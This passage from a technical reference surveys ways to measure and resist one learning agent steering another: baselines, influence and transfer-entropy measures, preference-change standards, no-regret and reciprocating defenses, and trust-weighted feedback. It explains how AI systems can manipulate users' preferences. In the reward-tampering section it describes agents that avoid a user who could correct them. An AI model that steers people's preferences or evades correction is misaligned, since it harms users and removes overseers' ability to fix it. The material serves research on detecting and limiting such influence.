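In both cases the steering agent would have lost if its target hadn't learned. The target can lose because of what it learns, as ShapeLLM's target did, or because of what the steering agent does. Firm 2 lost 8 when its rival flooded the market, and won back 1 by adapting. Someone who measured only the target's loss through learning would wrongly conclude that firm 2 had benefited from being steered.

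### What to compare with

A policy of inaction can also stand in for the steering agent, in place of a naive learner. Carroll and colleagues use this comparison for AI systems. They define a person's "natural reward evolution" as the way her reward function would change over time if the system always did nothing, and say that a system influences her reward if it changes that evolution in any way.

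For firms, inaction would mean selling nothing, so if its rival were inactive, Firm 2 would be a monopolist, selling 6 units at a price of 6 and earning 36. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters for three targets from earlier examples: the firm that earns 9 beside a steering rival, the player who gets 1.8 against an extortionist, and ShapeLLM's target, which gets 0.10. A fair partner here is a firm that sells 3 units if its rival does too, or a player that cooperates if its partner does.

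| Baseline | Steered firm | Extorted player | ShapeLLM's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −7 | +0.8 | −0.90 |
| Fair partner | −9 | −1.2 | −2.90 |
| Nobody | −27 | no game | no game |

If the baseline is the absence of the other agent, ordinary competition counts as harm, since even a naive rival reduces firm 2's profit by 20. If the baseline is a fair partner, a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma appears to harm its partner by 2 because it fails to cooperate. Using a naive learner as the baseline avoids both problems and isolates the effect of steering. But two naive learners do so badly together in the prisoner's dilemma that an extortionist appears to help its partner by comparison. When the naive baseline is this poor, the comparison with a fair partner is worth reporting too.

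For an AI system and its user, inaction is the more natural choice, but it can be hard to define. A video site, for example, has to put something on its front page. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction can't be defined.

### Value influence

Payoff changes require whole control runs. A measure called value influence works on single moves instead. Zhou, Hong and Kao introduced it in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, adapting a score from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019). The influence of player 1's move on player 2 is

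VI(1→2) = Q²(a¹, a²) − average of Q²(b, a²) over the moves b that player 1 usually makes

where Q² is player 2's expected return. In words, it is how much better or worse off player 2 is than if player 1 had done what it usually does.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's cooperation raises player 2's payoff by 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability p, the influence of cooperating is therefore 3(1 − p) and the influence of defecting is −3p.

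| Player 1 usually cooperates | Influence of cooperating | Influence of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | +0.15 | −2.85 |
| 50% of the time | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5% of the time | +2.85 | −0.15 |
| Never | – | 0 |

The sign of value influence shows whether a move helps or harms the other agent, compared with the player's usual behavior. Because of this baseline, a player that always defects has no influence by this measure, although its partner would get 3 more from a cooperator. The positive and negative values always cancel when weighted by how often the player makes each move. For example, if a player makes one of two moves 95% of the time, 0.95 × 0.15 equals 0.05 × 2.85. So value influence can be used to compare one move with another, but not to measure how much harm a whole policy does.

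This affected the training of Zhou, Hong and Kao's Reciprocators, agents that receive extra reward for answering help with help and harm with harm. Against a naive learner, a Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The researchers attribute this to the naive learner's influence falling towards zero once its behaviour became predictable. The Reciprocator then had little to reciprocate and went back to defecting, until the naive learner changed its behaviour and the influence reappeared.

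An opponent can also exploit a baseline based on its own past behavior. If it has defected so often that others expect it to cooperate only 5% of the time, a single cooperative move earns it a credit of 2.85. Zhou, Hong and Kao reduce this risk by estimating the baseline from many past episodes and updating it only occasionally.

Value influence is also an incomplete measure of steering because it leaves out what the target will learn. Its expected returns assume that both players' policies stay fixed. If a steering agent plays tit-for-tat for one episode to make its target more cooperative, its cooperative moves count as benefits, even if it exploits the target in the next two episodes.

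Reciprocators also keep a running score of net influence:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + VI(2→1) − VI(1→2)

This score comes close to measuring asymmetry directly. Suppose each player usually cooperates half the time. If player 2 cooperates and player 1 defects, player 1's score rises by 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3, the amount it "owes". But if both defect, the score changes by −1.5 − (−1.5) = 0, even though each has harmed the other.

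### Influence measured in bits

Other measures ignore payoffs and ask how much one agent's move changes another's behaviour. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the influence of agent k on agent j as

D( p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) ‖ p(aʲ | s) )

Here p(aʲ | aᵏ, s) gives the probabilities of j's actions in situation s after k's actual move, and p(aʲ | s) gives their average over all the moves k might have made. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. Averaged over many situations, the formula gives the mutual information between the two agents' moves, which is how many bits of information knowing one move provides about the other.

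Suppose a rival courier repeatedly tells the delivery robot which of two roads is clear. It names each road equally often, and the robot always follows the advice. Without a message, the robot has a 50% chance of taking either road. After the message, its choice is certain, so the influence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The influence is also 1 bit if the courier always names the blocked road. The measure shows how much the courier influences the robot compared with sending no message, but it gives honest advice and sabotage the same score.

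Jaques and colleagues designed the measure as a reward, to get agents to coordinate in two apple-gathering games, Cleanup and Harvest. Groups rewarded for influence did collect more in total. One agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple and to stand still otherwise, so other agents could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see. In a version with explicit messages, the agents most influenced by messages also earned more themselves. The correlation across 100 training set-ups was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

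They concede that an agent's actions may influence others non-cooperatively, but argue that messages are safer because a listener trained only on its own reward can ignore a message that doesn't help it, and a speaker that lies in repeated play will lose its influence. The correlations support this for their games. The argument is weak as a general guarantee, because a learner that is free to respond as it likes can still learn the wrong response. ShapeLLM's target also trained only on its own payoffs and could have defected at any time.

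*MAGIC* (2026) scores an agent's influence by using a learned model to predict how its teammates' futures would differ if it had acted differently. It then filters this score by the team's advantage, so that influence counts according to how the team fares. This suits teammates with a shared goal, but a team total is a poor guide to harm between opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, ShapeLLM raised the players' combined payoff from 2.00 to 4.06 while its target's payoff fell from 1.00 to 0.10. A filter for steering would have to use the target's own original reward.

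Mutual information between moves also depends on when it is measured, because it can't exceed the uncertainty in the target's own behaviour. At the end of training, ShapeLLM's target cooperated in more than 99% of rounds, so the steering agent's moves could carry at most 0.08 bits of information about the target's next move, out of a possible 1. Exploitation was at its worst by then, but most of the influence had happened during training. In Jaques and colleagues' message experiments, influence was above its own average in less than 10% of steps, so an average over a whole run can hide brief periods of strong influence.

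An agent can also have influence that it doesn't use. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) measures this with *transfer empowerment*, the highest mutual information between an agent's moves and its partner's responses that the agent could achieve by changing how often it chooses each move. A player that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner exerts no measurable influence because its move never varies, but its transfer empowerment is 1 bit because the partner would copy whatever it did.

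### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy needs only a record of what both agents did, so an outsider could compute it without access to either agent's policy. From agent X to agent Y, it is

T(X→Y) = H(Y's next move | Y's past) − H(Y's next move | Y's past and X's past)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. It measures how much X's history helps to predict Y, beyond what Y's own history already reveals. *Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult* (2022) combines the two directions into one score for asymmetric influence. The score lies between −1 and 1 and reaches either end only if the transfer entropy in one direction is zero. The difference between the two directions divided by their sum has this property.

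In the prisoner's dilemma, such a score can identify the wrong agent as the influential one. Suppose a target still cooperates at random, half the time, against an extortionist that cooperates with probability 0.6 after the target has cooperated and never after it has defected. The target's last move then gives 0.40 bits of information about the extortionist's next move, while the extortionist's moves give none about the target's. The score therefore assigns all the influence to the target, even though the extortionist's responsiveness is what will teach the target to cooperate. That effect appears only when the target updates its policy, so it is missing from a record of one episode.

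Analysing a whole training run introduces a different error. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) applied transfer entropy to pairs of learners from separate runs, which couldn't have influenced each other. The usual test shuffles one agent's moves many times and detects influence if the real record gives a higher value than nearly all the shuffled ones. It should wrongly detect influence in about 5% of such pairs. It did so in all 2,000 pairs in a social dilemma and in 99.95% of pairs in a coordination game.

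Exploration caused the error. Learners usually try many random moves early in training and fewer later, so both agents' behaviour drifts over the run. Shuffling removes this drift, which makes the real record look connected by comparison. Any two drifting records would produce the same error, and Papadopoulos and Psannis reproduced it with random sequences that involved no agents.

One remedy, leaving out the early part of training, cut the error rate to 3.05% in the social dilemma but only to 11.8% in the coordination game. Another, shuffling moves only within short blocks of training time to preserve the drift, gave error rates of 5.25% and 5.50% in the two games, respectively. With four learners instead of one in the social dilemma, the two remedies gave error rates of 8.20% and 9.80%, which were both too high.

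Both remedies are poorly suited to detecting steering. Leaving out early training discards two thirds of each run, including much of the period in which a target learns to be exploited. Shuffling within blocks treats slow change as background. Papadopoulos and Psannis found that when real influence built up slowly, shuffling detected less of it than leaving out early training did. Steering typically works slowly, so the test that guards better against false alarms may also miss real steering.

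Transfer entropy is open to doubt even without drift. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that it can overestimate the flow of information and underestimate influence, because it attributes to one source effects that have no single source. For example, a player might cooperate if the two players' last moves matched and defect if they didn't. If its partner moves at random, neither player's last move alone helps predict what the player will do next. The two moves together determine it completely, but transfer entropy attributes the full bit to the partner.

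### How far one agent's choice moves another's update

Unlike the measures in bits, one part of LOLA's shaping term measures influence on learning directly. It is the amount one agent's next update shifts when the other changes its policy slightly. In the duopoly, if both firms are naive and learn in steps of 0.1, this sensitivity is −0.1 in each direction.

If firm 1 adopts LOLA and keeps its step size, the measure remains −0.1 in each direction. The shaping term h·x₁ doesn't contain firm 2's quantity, so firm 1's updates respond to firm 2 as before. With h at 0.5, firm 1 earns a profit of 18 and firm 2 earns 9. The measure shows no asymmetry, even though both firms had the same opportunity to steer and only firm 1 used it.

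Measuring influence by where the quantities settle, instead of by the next step, is worse because it makes the steering firm look like the more easily influenced of the two. For each extra unit its rival sells, a naive firm eventually sells half a unit less, while a LOLA firm with h at 0.5 sells two thirds of a unit less, because its resting quantity is (12 − x₂)/1.5.

Sensitivity is still useful as a measure of exposure. If firm 2 learned in steps of 0.2 and firm 1 in steps of 0.1, firm 2 would be twice as sensitive, so a rival could move it twice as far in one update. Researchers can estimate sensitivity without knowing the learning rule by making small random changes to one agent's behaviour and recording how the other's next update changes. They have to look at payoffs to determine whether anyone exploits the exposure and who loses by it.

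### Settings that control the steering agent

The weight a steering agent puts on shaping its opponent and the accuracy of its opponent model both seem like ready-made measures of asymmetry. The agent with the more accurate model should be able to steer the other more effectively.

In the version of Advantage Alignment that Duque and colleagues used for climate investment, the weight β multiplies a term in the agent's own training objective. The formula doesn't depend on how much the other agents change. With the same β, an agent could strongly influence a fast learner and have no effect on an opponent that never learns. β also can't be used to compare methods, because M-FOS and ShapeLLM have no such weight.

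The anticipated step size h plays a similar role in the duopoly. A higher h always lowers firm 2's profit but raises firm 1's only up to a point, so in this example h tracks the harm to firm 2 but not firm 1's gain.

The accuracy of an agent's model of its opponent is no better as a measure. A LOLA firm facing a firm that learns in steps of 0.1 gains more and harms its opponent more when it wrongly assumes steps of 0.5 than when its estimate is correct, because the error happens to compensate for LOLA's short lookahead. An accurate model can also serve a helpful purpose, as when Dezfouli and colleagues used the same model of people to train both MAX and FAIR.

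Experimenters can vary β, or degrade one agent's model of the other by known amounts, and plot the target's loss at each level. This would test whether a better model leads to more exploitation, but they would still need a separate measure of the loss.

### Distance between learned rewards

None of the measures so far would distinguish a target that behaves differently from one that has acquired a new goal. A direct way to do so is to train two copies of the target, one with the steering agent and one without, and compare the rewards they learn.

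A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so comparing the choices they predict is safer than comparing the scores themselves. In the example of the polite and blunt answers, reversing 30 labels lowered the polite answer's predicted chance of winning from 80% to 50%. The distance for that pair is 30 percentage points, and averaging the distances over a fixed set of pairs gives the distance for the whole reward model.

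The same distance can change an assistant's decisions or leave them as they were. An assistant in the vaccine game makes 90 of type one if its estimate of θ is above 5/9. Moving the estimate from 0.54 to 0.57 changes what it makes, but moving it from 0.6 to 0.9 does not. An evaluation should therefore report the number of decisions that changed along with the distance.

People can't be copied, so two randomly chosen groups have to take the place of the two copies. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence suits this comparison because it compares probabilities over how preferences develop, and people's preferences also change without any AI system. Their definition only shows whether there is influence, but it can easily be extended to measure how much. If 30% of people would have come to believe a conspiracy theory anyway, and 45% of a system's users do, the system has raised the share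 of believers among its users by 15 percentage points.

Two tests help separate the kinds of change in a single target. The first is to remove the steering agent, which is enough to restore a selfish firm's output. The second is to give the target the information it lacks, which is enough to bring the delivery robot back to the river road. If the new behaviour persists after both tests, the target has probably acquired a different reward. The second test can never be completed with people, because no one can give them all the information they lack.

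### Which preferences should judge the loss?

Once the target's reward has changed, we can judge whether it lost by its original reward or by its new one, and these can give different answers. Suppose firm 2 comes to value firm 1's profit as much as its own (c = 1) and leaves the market. Its payoff falls from 16 to 0 under its original reward, but rises from 32 at the old equilibrium to 36 under its new reward, which is the two firms' total profit.

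Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for training AI systems whose users' preferences can change. These objectives work equally well as standards for judging harm. The table applies the most relevant ones to firm 2 and to Bob after a system has exposed him to conspiracy theories for three steps.

| Standard | Bob's total rating | Change for firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | −300 | −16 |
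| Preferences at each moment | +100 | +20 |
| Final preferences | +300 | +4 |
| Preferences he or it would have had without the influence | −300 | −16 |

The original preferences are a useful baseline because the steering agent can't have influenced them, provided someone recorded them before the two met. But people sometimes outgrow what they first wanted. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have come to question them. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man achieve his greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, and he then dislikes the life. By his original preferences, this is still a success. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system first met him, letting him stop would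 count as harm by the same standard.

Judging each moment by the preferences of that moment respects the person living through it, but it also lets an agent improve the result by making its target easier to please. A change in the reward's scale can also inflate the score. Firm 2's score rises from 16 to 36, but 16 of those 20 points come from the change of scale, since the old outcome scores 32 under the new reward.

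One reason to use final preferences is that people often judge an experience best in hindsight. But this standard ignores earlier preferences, so a steering agent can do anything to the target as long as the target approves by the end. Carroll and colleagues point out that by this standard even a single exposure is the right choice for Bob. They compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

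Measuring influence against the preferences a person would have had without the system leaves room for her to change in her own way. This avoids the worst of the lock-in, but nobody can observe those preferences directly. They may also be worse than the ones a good teacher or therapist would have helped her develop.

Another candidate is what the target would endorse with full information and after careful reflection. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of standard a privileged reward, and don't object to it if someone can identify the right one. Identifying it requires a value judgement about which version of a person has authority, and the ideal version may be one the person could never become. A more modest substitute is to ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. In another example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later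 asks it to forget that and order some. Her first instruction is a preference about her future preferences. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express this directly, and they suggest extending it.

They also propose a standard that avoids choosing. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every preference the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

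where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The authors regard this caution as the main weakness of the standard, since a system trained to meet it may often have to do nothing at all. It is much less of a weakness in a measure. Recording that firm 2 lost 16 by one standard and gained 4 by another doesn't stop anyone from acting.

The conditions for hacking another agent's reward use that agent's original reward, mainly because a steering agent could otherwise influence the standard used to judge it. This works well for a firm whose owners still want profit. But for a person who has changed over years, using only the original reward decides too much by definition, so the person's later preferences should be recorded too.

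### Two directions, several figures

Measuring asymmetry as the influence in one direction minus the influence in the other can hide harm that both agents suffer. In the price war between two LOLA firms, firm 2 would earn 18 if only it steered and firm 1 were naive. Because firm 1 steers too, firm 2 earns 11.52, so firm 1's steering lowers firm 2's earnings by 6.48. Firm 2's steering lowers firm 1's earnings by the same amount, so the difference is zero.

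The difference is also zero for two naive firms at the ordinary equilibrium, because neither steers the other, and for the players in Stag Hunt, who gained 2.66 each. The two directions of influence have to be kept separate because the difference can be zero under mutual harm, mutual help or no influence.

The following set of figures is a synthesis made for this reference, not an established standard.

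| Figure | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Each agent's payoff change by its original reward, for each direction | Both agents' payoffs, and control runs with a naive learner in the steering agent's place |
| The part of each change that comes through the target's learning | A saved copy of the target from the control runs, to play against the steering agent |
| The change in the target's behaviour, with the steering agent present and after it has gone | The target's choices in a fixed set of situations |
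| The change in the target's learned reward, and its payoff change by the new reward | The reward model, or choices between fixed pairs of options by steered and unsteered targets |
| The spread of all these figures | Several independent runs |

Applied to the running examples, the payoff figures look like this.

| Case | Steering agent | Steering agent's gain through learning | Target, by its original reward | Target, by its new reward |
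|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeLLM, prisoner's dilemma | +2.96 | +2.99 | −0.90 | reward unchanged |
| One steering firm | +2 | +6 | −7 | reward unchanged |
| Two steering firms, in either direction | +2.52 | +5.76 | −6.48 | reward unchanged |
| Firm 2 with c at 1 | +20 | +24 | −16 | +4 |

In the price war, each firm gains by steering when the other's steering is held fixed, and each harms the other, so both meet the conditions for hacking the other's reward. Yet they earn 4.48 less than they would if neither steered. That comparison needs one more control run, in which neither firm steers.

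All of these data are easy to collect for simulated agents. With people, researchers can't save a copy of the target, and a randomised control group gives only averages, which can show that a chatbot shifted its users' preferences but not which users it shifted. To measure how one firm's pricing program steers another's, an outsider would need both firms' profits and a working copy of the target's program, and neither firm has much reason to hand them over.

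## How a learner can limit the damage

A target usually can't see its opponent's payoffs or learning rule, but it knows its own payoffs and can change how it learns from them. It can also retaliate or be more careful about whose feedback it believes. All of these defenses have drawbacks, sometimes including the loss of cooperation.

### Regret

Some learning rules come with a guarantee that holds against any opponent. It concerns regret, which compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by sticking to one action throughout, against the same moves by the opponent:

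regret = (total from the best single action − actual total) / number of rounds

A no-regret rule brings this average down to zero or below as the game goes on. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that such a rule has to involve chance, because an opponent that can predict the next move can make it the wrong one every time. A common example is exponential weights, which picks each action with a probability proportional to

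(1 + ε)^(U/h)

where U is what the action would have earned so far, h is the highest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. With k actions, n rounds and a well-chosen ε, the expected regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n).

Matching pennies has two actions and payoffs that span 2 points, so the limit is 0.33 points per round after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. One of the two fixed strategies, always heads or always tails, would have at least broken even, so the learner's expected loss is no more than this limit. ShapeLLM's target lost 0.99 points per round in this game.

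In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whichever move the opponent makes. A learner's average regret per round therefore equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. ShapeLLM's target cooperated in nearly all of them. A no-regret learner has to stop cooperating, and then no opponent can average more than 1 point per round against it.

But a learner that minimizes regret would also stop cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, and earn 1 when it could have earned 3. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that a defection brings. A learner could instead treat whole policies as its actions and compare them over long episodes. It could then learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but a steering agent could extort it again and earn up to 3.67.

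### Swap regret and the Stackelberg cap

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study how much an opponent that plans ahead can earn from a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent would earn by committing to a strategy first (18 in the duopoly). Under mild assumptions, the opponent can always get arbitrarily close to this value by playing almost exactly as a leader would until the learner settles on its best reply.

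An opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value if one player's gain is always the other's loss, or if the learner has only two actions. When the learner has three or more actions, there are games in which an opponent can earn more than that against any "mean-based" learner, meaning one that favours whichever action would have done best so far. Exponential weights is one example.

The duopoly is one of these games. Suppose firm 2 always makes its best reply to firm 1's average sales so far. Firm 1 sells 8 units for the first third of a long run and 5 after that.

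| | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Remaining time | 5 | 2, rising to 3 | 21.62 on average | 11.5 on average |
| Whole run | 6 on average | | 19.75 | 9 |

Firm 1 earns more than 18 because firm 2 is still reacting to the early flood of goods long after it has ended. Yet firm 2 has no regret, because its best fixed quantity against an average of 6 would have been 3, which would also have earned it 9.

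Swap regret is a stricter test that exposes the mistake. It asks how much the agent would have gained by replacing each of its actions with another one wherever it occurred:

swap regret = highest average, over all replacement rules π, of [payoff of π(action) − payoff of action]

Firm 2 would have earned 12.25 instead of 11.5 in the later period if it had sold 3.5 whenever it sold more than 2. Averaged over the whole run, its swap regret is 0.5 per round.

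Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose swap regret tends to zero. In the duopoly, if firm 2 has no swap regret, each quantity it sells must be its best reply to the average quantity firm 1 sold in those same rounds. Firm 1 would have earned at least as much in those rounds by selling that average every time. A Stackelberg leader does the same thing, choosing a fixed quantity to which firm 2 gives its best reply, so firm 1 can't have earned more than the leader's profit of 18.

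*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold an opponent to about the Stackelberg value. It shows how to turn any sequence of payoffs on which a learner has high swap regret into a game where an opponent beats the Stackelberg value by half that regret. The constructed game may be odd, since the opponent has eight actions when the learner has three, so the result doesn't mean that a learner with swap regret is exploitable in every game it is likely to play.

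A learner can convert a no-regret rule into one without swap regret by running a separate copy of the rule for each action. Each copy learns only from its own share of the experience, so learning takes longer.

The protection is also limited. Firm 2 earned 9 when firm 1 exploited its slow averaging, and it still earns 9 against an ordinary Stackelberg leader, so the better learning rule lowers firm 1's profit by 1.75 without raising firm 2's. The rule does not protect firm 2 from a rival that is willing to lose money to hurt it. A rival that sells 12 units drives the price to zero, which leaves firm 2 with no profitable reply.

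Facing several learners can weaken the steering agent's position. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the steering agent earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The learners can settle into coordinated play that the steering agent wouldn't have predicted from their separate best replies. It can still guarantee itself a lower payoff that allows for such coordination.

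### Learners that store value estimates

Q-learning has no general guarantee of this kind. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies opponents that know the target's Q-learning algorithm. Such an opponent can treat the target's estimates as the state of a system and plan moves that steer them.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates that it can deliver 5 parcels an hour by the river road and 4 by the high street. A rival blocks the river road so that the robot delivers only 3 an hour there, and each blocked trip moves the robot's estimate a tenth of the way towards 3. The estimate is 4.06 after six trips and 3.96 after seven. The robot now prefers the high street, so it stops testing the river road and the rival can stop blocking it.

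The robot can fix this with little loss by exploring occasionally. If it takes the road that looks worse on one trip in twenty, it loses 0.05 parcels an hour in normal times. Once the rival has stopped, a single trip along the clear river road raises the robot's estimate back to 4.06. The rival would therefore have to keep blocking the road to keep steering the robot.

### Users who mislead their own agents

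A safe learning rule protects the goal an agent was given, but the agent's user may have reasons to give it a false one. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan consider users who each describe their costs or values to a regret-minimising agent and let it play for them. One of their examples is a duopoly, with the numbers restated here in the units of the two firms.

If both users are honest, the agents settle at 4 units each, and each firm earns 16. If firm 1's user instead tells her agent that every unit brings in 3 more than its price, the agent sells 6 units. Firm 2's agent, whose user is still honest, learns to sell 3, and firm 1's real profit rises to 18. Firm 1's user has become the Stackelberg leader by misinforming an ordinary learning algorithm.

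Firm 2's user can lie in response. Her best lie is to claim a bonus of 2.25 per unit, which raises her profit from 9 to 10.1 and cuts firm 1's from 18 to 11.8. If both users keep adjusting, they each end up claiming 2.4 and earning 11.52, the same as two LOLA firms. Each gains by lying whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both were honest.

Misreporting can benefit both users. In another of their games, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Its user earns 2 if both users are honest, but can get close to 3.5 by misreporting. When the other user misreports too, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, which are both higher than with honest reports. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with such an action has a reason to misreport whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the honest one, if she can misreport her payoffs freely enough.

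### Answering in kind

Retaliation can offer what the cap can't, because it gives the steering agent a reason to stop. The Reciprocator, from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, builds it into the learner's reward. If the Reciprocator is player 1, its extra reward at each step is

B(t − 1) × VI(1→2)

where B is the running balance of help and harm between the players, and VI is the value influence of the Reciprocator's own move. Suppose both players have so far cooperated half the time. If the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects, the balance is −3. Defecting in the next round then earns the Reciprocator an extra 4.5, and cooperating costs it 4.5. If it was the one that defected, the signs are reversed and it earns the bonus by making amends.

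Zhou, Hong and Kao compared how Reciprocators and naive learners performed against the same opponents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2.

| Opponent | Naive learner earns | Opponent earns | Reciprocator earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.52 | −1.30 | −1.05 | −1.08 |
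| M-FOS | −1.88 | −0.65 | −1.06 | −0.98 |

M-FOS still earned slightly more than the Reciprocator, but it gained far less than it did against a naive learner. The Reciprocator limited M-FOS's gains using ordinary gradient steps and no model of how its opponent learns.

The evidence for resistance to exploitation comes only from this game, in a version with exact payoffs. In the Coin Game, the researchers tested Reciprocators only against naive learners and copies of themselves, because training M-FOS against an opponent that settles so slowly would have taken too much computing. The naive learners came to prefer coins of their own colour, and more strongly than they did with M-FOS. The method also assumes that the Reciprocator can see the other agent's rewards, and the researchers chose the weight on reciprocity by hand. If that weight is too high, the agent will give up reward to reciprocate.

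#### When retaliation pays

Retaliation works if the opponent is still adapting and if punishing it takes little reward away from the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that answers defection with defection gets 1 instead of 0, so it loses no reward in that round by punishing.

In the duopoly, firm 2 can punish a rival that sells 6 by refusing to cut its own output. If it stays at 4, it earns 8 instead of the 9 it would get by adapting, while firm 1's earnings drop to 12. If firm 1 is a naive learner with a step size of 0.1, it cuts its output to 5.6, and firm 2 already earns 9.6. Even a LOLA firm with h at 0.5 cuts back to 5.33, which leaves firm 2 with 10.67. But if firm 1 has permanently committed to 6, firm 2 loses 1 every round for no benefit.

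In Chicken, the punishment is a crash. With the payoffs from the ShapeLLM experiment, a driver who refuses to give way gets −5 instead of 1. If this eventually leads both drivers to swerve, the driver who refused gains 1 per round, so it takes more than six of those rounds to make up for each crash.

Two retaliators can also get stuck punishing each other. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average a payoff of 2 instead of 3 until another accident breaks the cycle. The Reciprocator's balance reduces this risk because each punishment reduces the debt.

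#### Practising against manipulators

A developer can also use opponent shaping before deployment to expose a learner to difficult partners. In games where the players share an interest, an adversary that only tries to lower the learner's score teaches it little. In an example from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), such an adversary always picks a move that leaves both players with −1, so the learner has nothing to learn.

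The method allows the adversary only moves that would be sensible with some partner. The adversary trains only on its own reward, but against a "manipulator" that uses opponent shaping to steer it towards policies that expose the learner's weaknesses. In the example, the learner learns to mix two moves, which guarantees it at least 0.5 with any sensible partner. The developers discard the manipulators after training. This prepares a learner for unfamiliar behaviour, but may not protect it while it continues to learn from a hostile partner.

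### Judging plans by the current reward

None of these methods helps a target that comes to want the wrong thing. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues propose that an agent should evaluate the future by its current reward function, even if it expects that function to change.

Suppose firm 2 can join a scheme that will make it value firm 1's profit as much as its own. If firm 2 counts whatever reward it will receive, it joins, because its reward would rise from 16 to 36. But joining would leave it with 0 as measured by its current reward, so it declines if it uses that measure instead.

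This works only if the agent can foresee the change. If its preferences shift a little with every batch of feedback, it may never face a distinct choice about whether to let them change. This also creates a problem for developers, because an agent that expects its later self to pursue a different reward has a reason to prevent any change, including a correction. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, an agent that wrongly values rocks has a reason to avoid the user who could correct it. They also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward would last forever, so it has no reason to avoid the user, but it won't avoid a manipulator either.

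Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, look at agents that learn their reward while acting on it. Such an agent may steer its own learning towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if feedback serves only as evidence about facts in the world that fix the right reward:

P(reward | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | history)

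Armstrong and colleagues prove that if an agent's learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent can't shift the reward it expects to learn by choosing a different policy. A robot that learns this way gains nothing by asking only the customers who like speed, because it takes into account whom it asked.

However, the guarantee covers only the agent's own actions. A rival can still plant false evidence, and the agent will believe it unless the possible worlds it considers include ones with such a rival. Even then, if the agent underestimates how many people the rival sways, it will be too confident in their answers. Like the shared value prior, this protection depends on the accuracy of its built-in assumption.

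### Learning from unreliable evaluators

Several methods from 2026 try to work out which feedback deserves belief. They differ mainly in what they take for granted.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α for each evaluator to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(r_A − r_B))

When the polite answer scores 1.39 higher than the blunt one, an evaluator with α = 1 prefers it 80% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers it only 20% of the time. Training fits the scores and the trust values (α) together, so the method can learn from an evaluator who reliably says the opposite of the truth by reversing her answers.

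One can't tell from the comparisons alone who is lying, because reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every prediction the same. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal scores and equal trust, so that the majority sets the initial direction. The table shows how often the method found the correct direction in 200 runs with simulated evaluators.

| Evaluators | Scores start equal | Scores start far apart at random |
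|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten evaluators, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable evaluators outnumbered adversarial ones. It was also tested on a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. With one in four evaluators adversarial, the method had a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons did roughly half as well, and one that treated all evaluators as equally reliable almost never succeeded.

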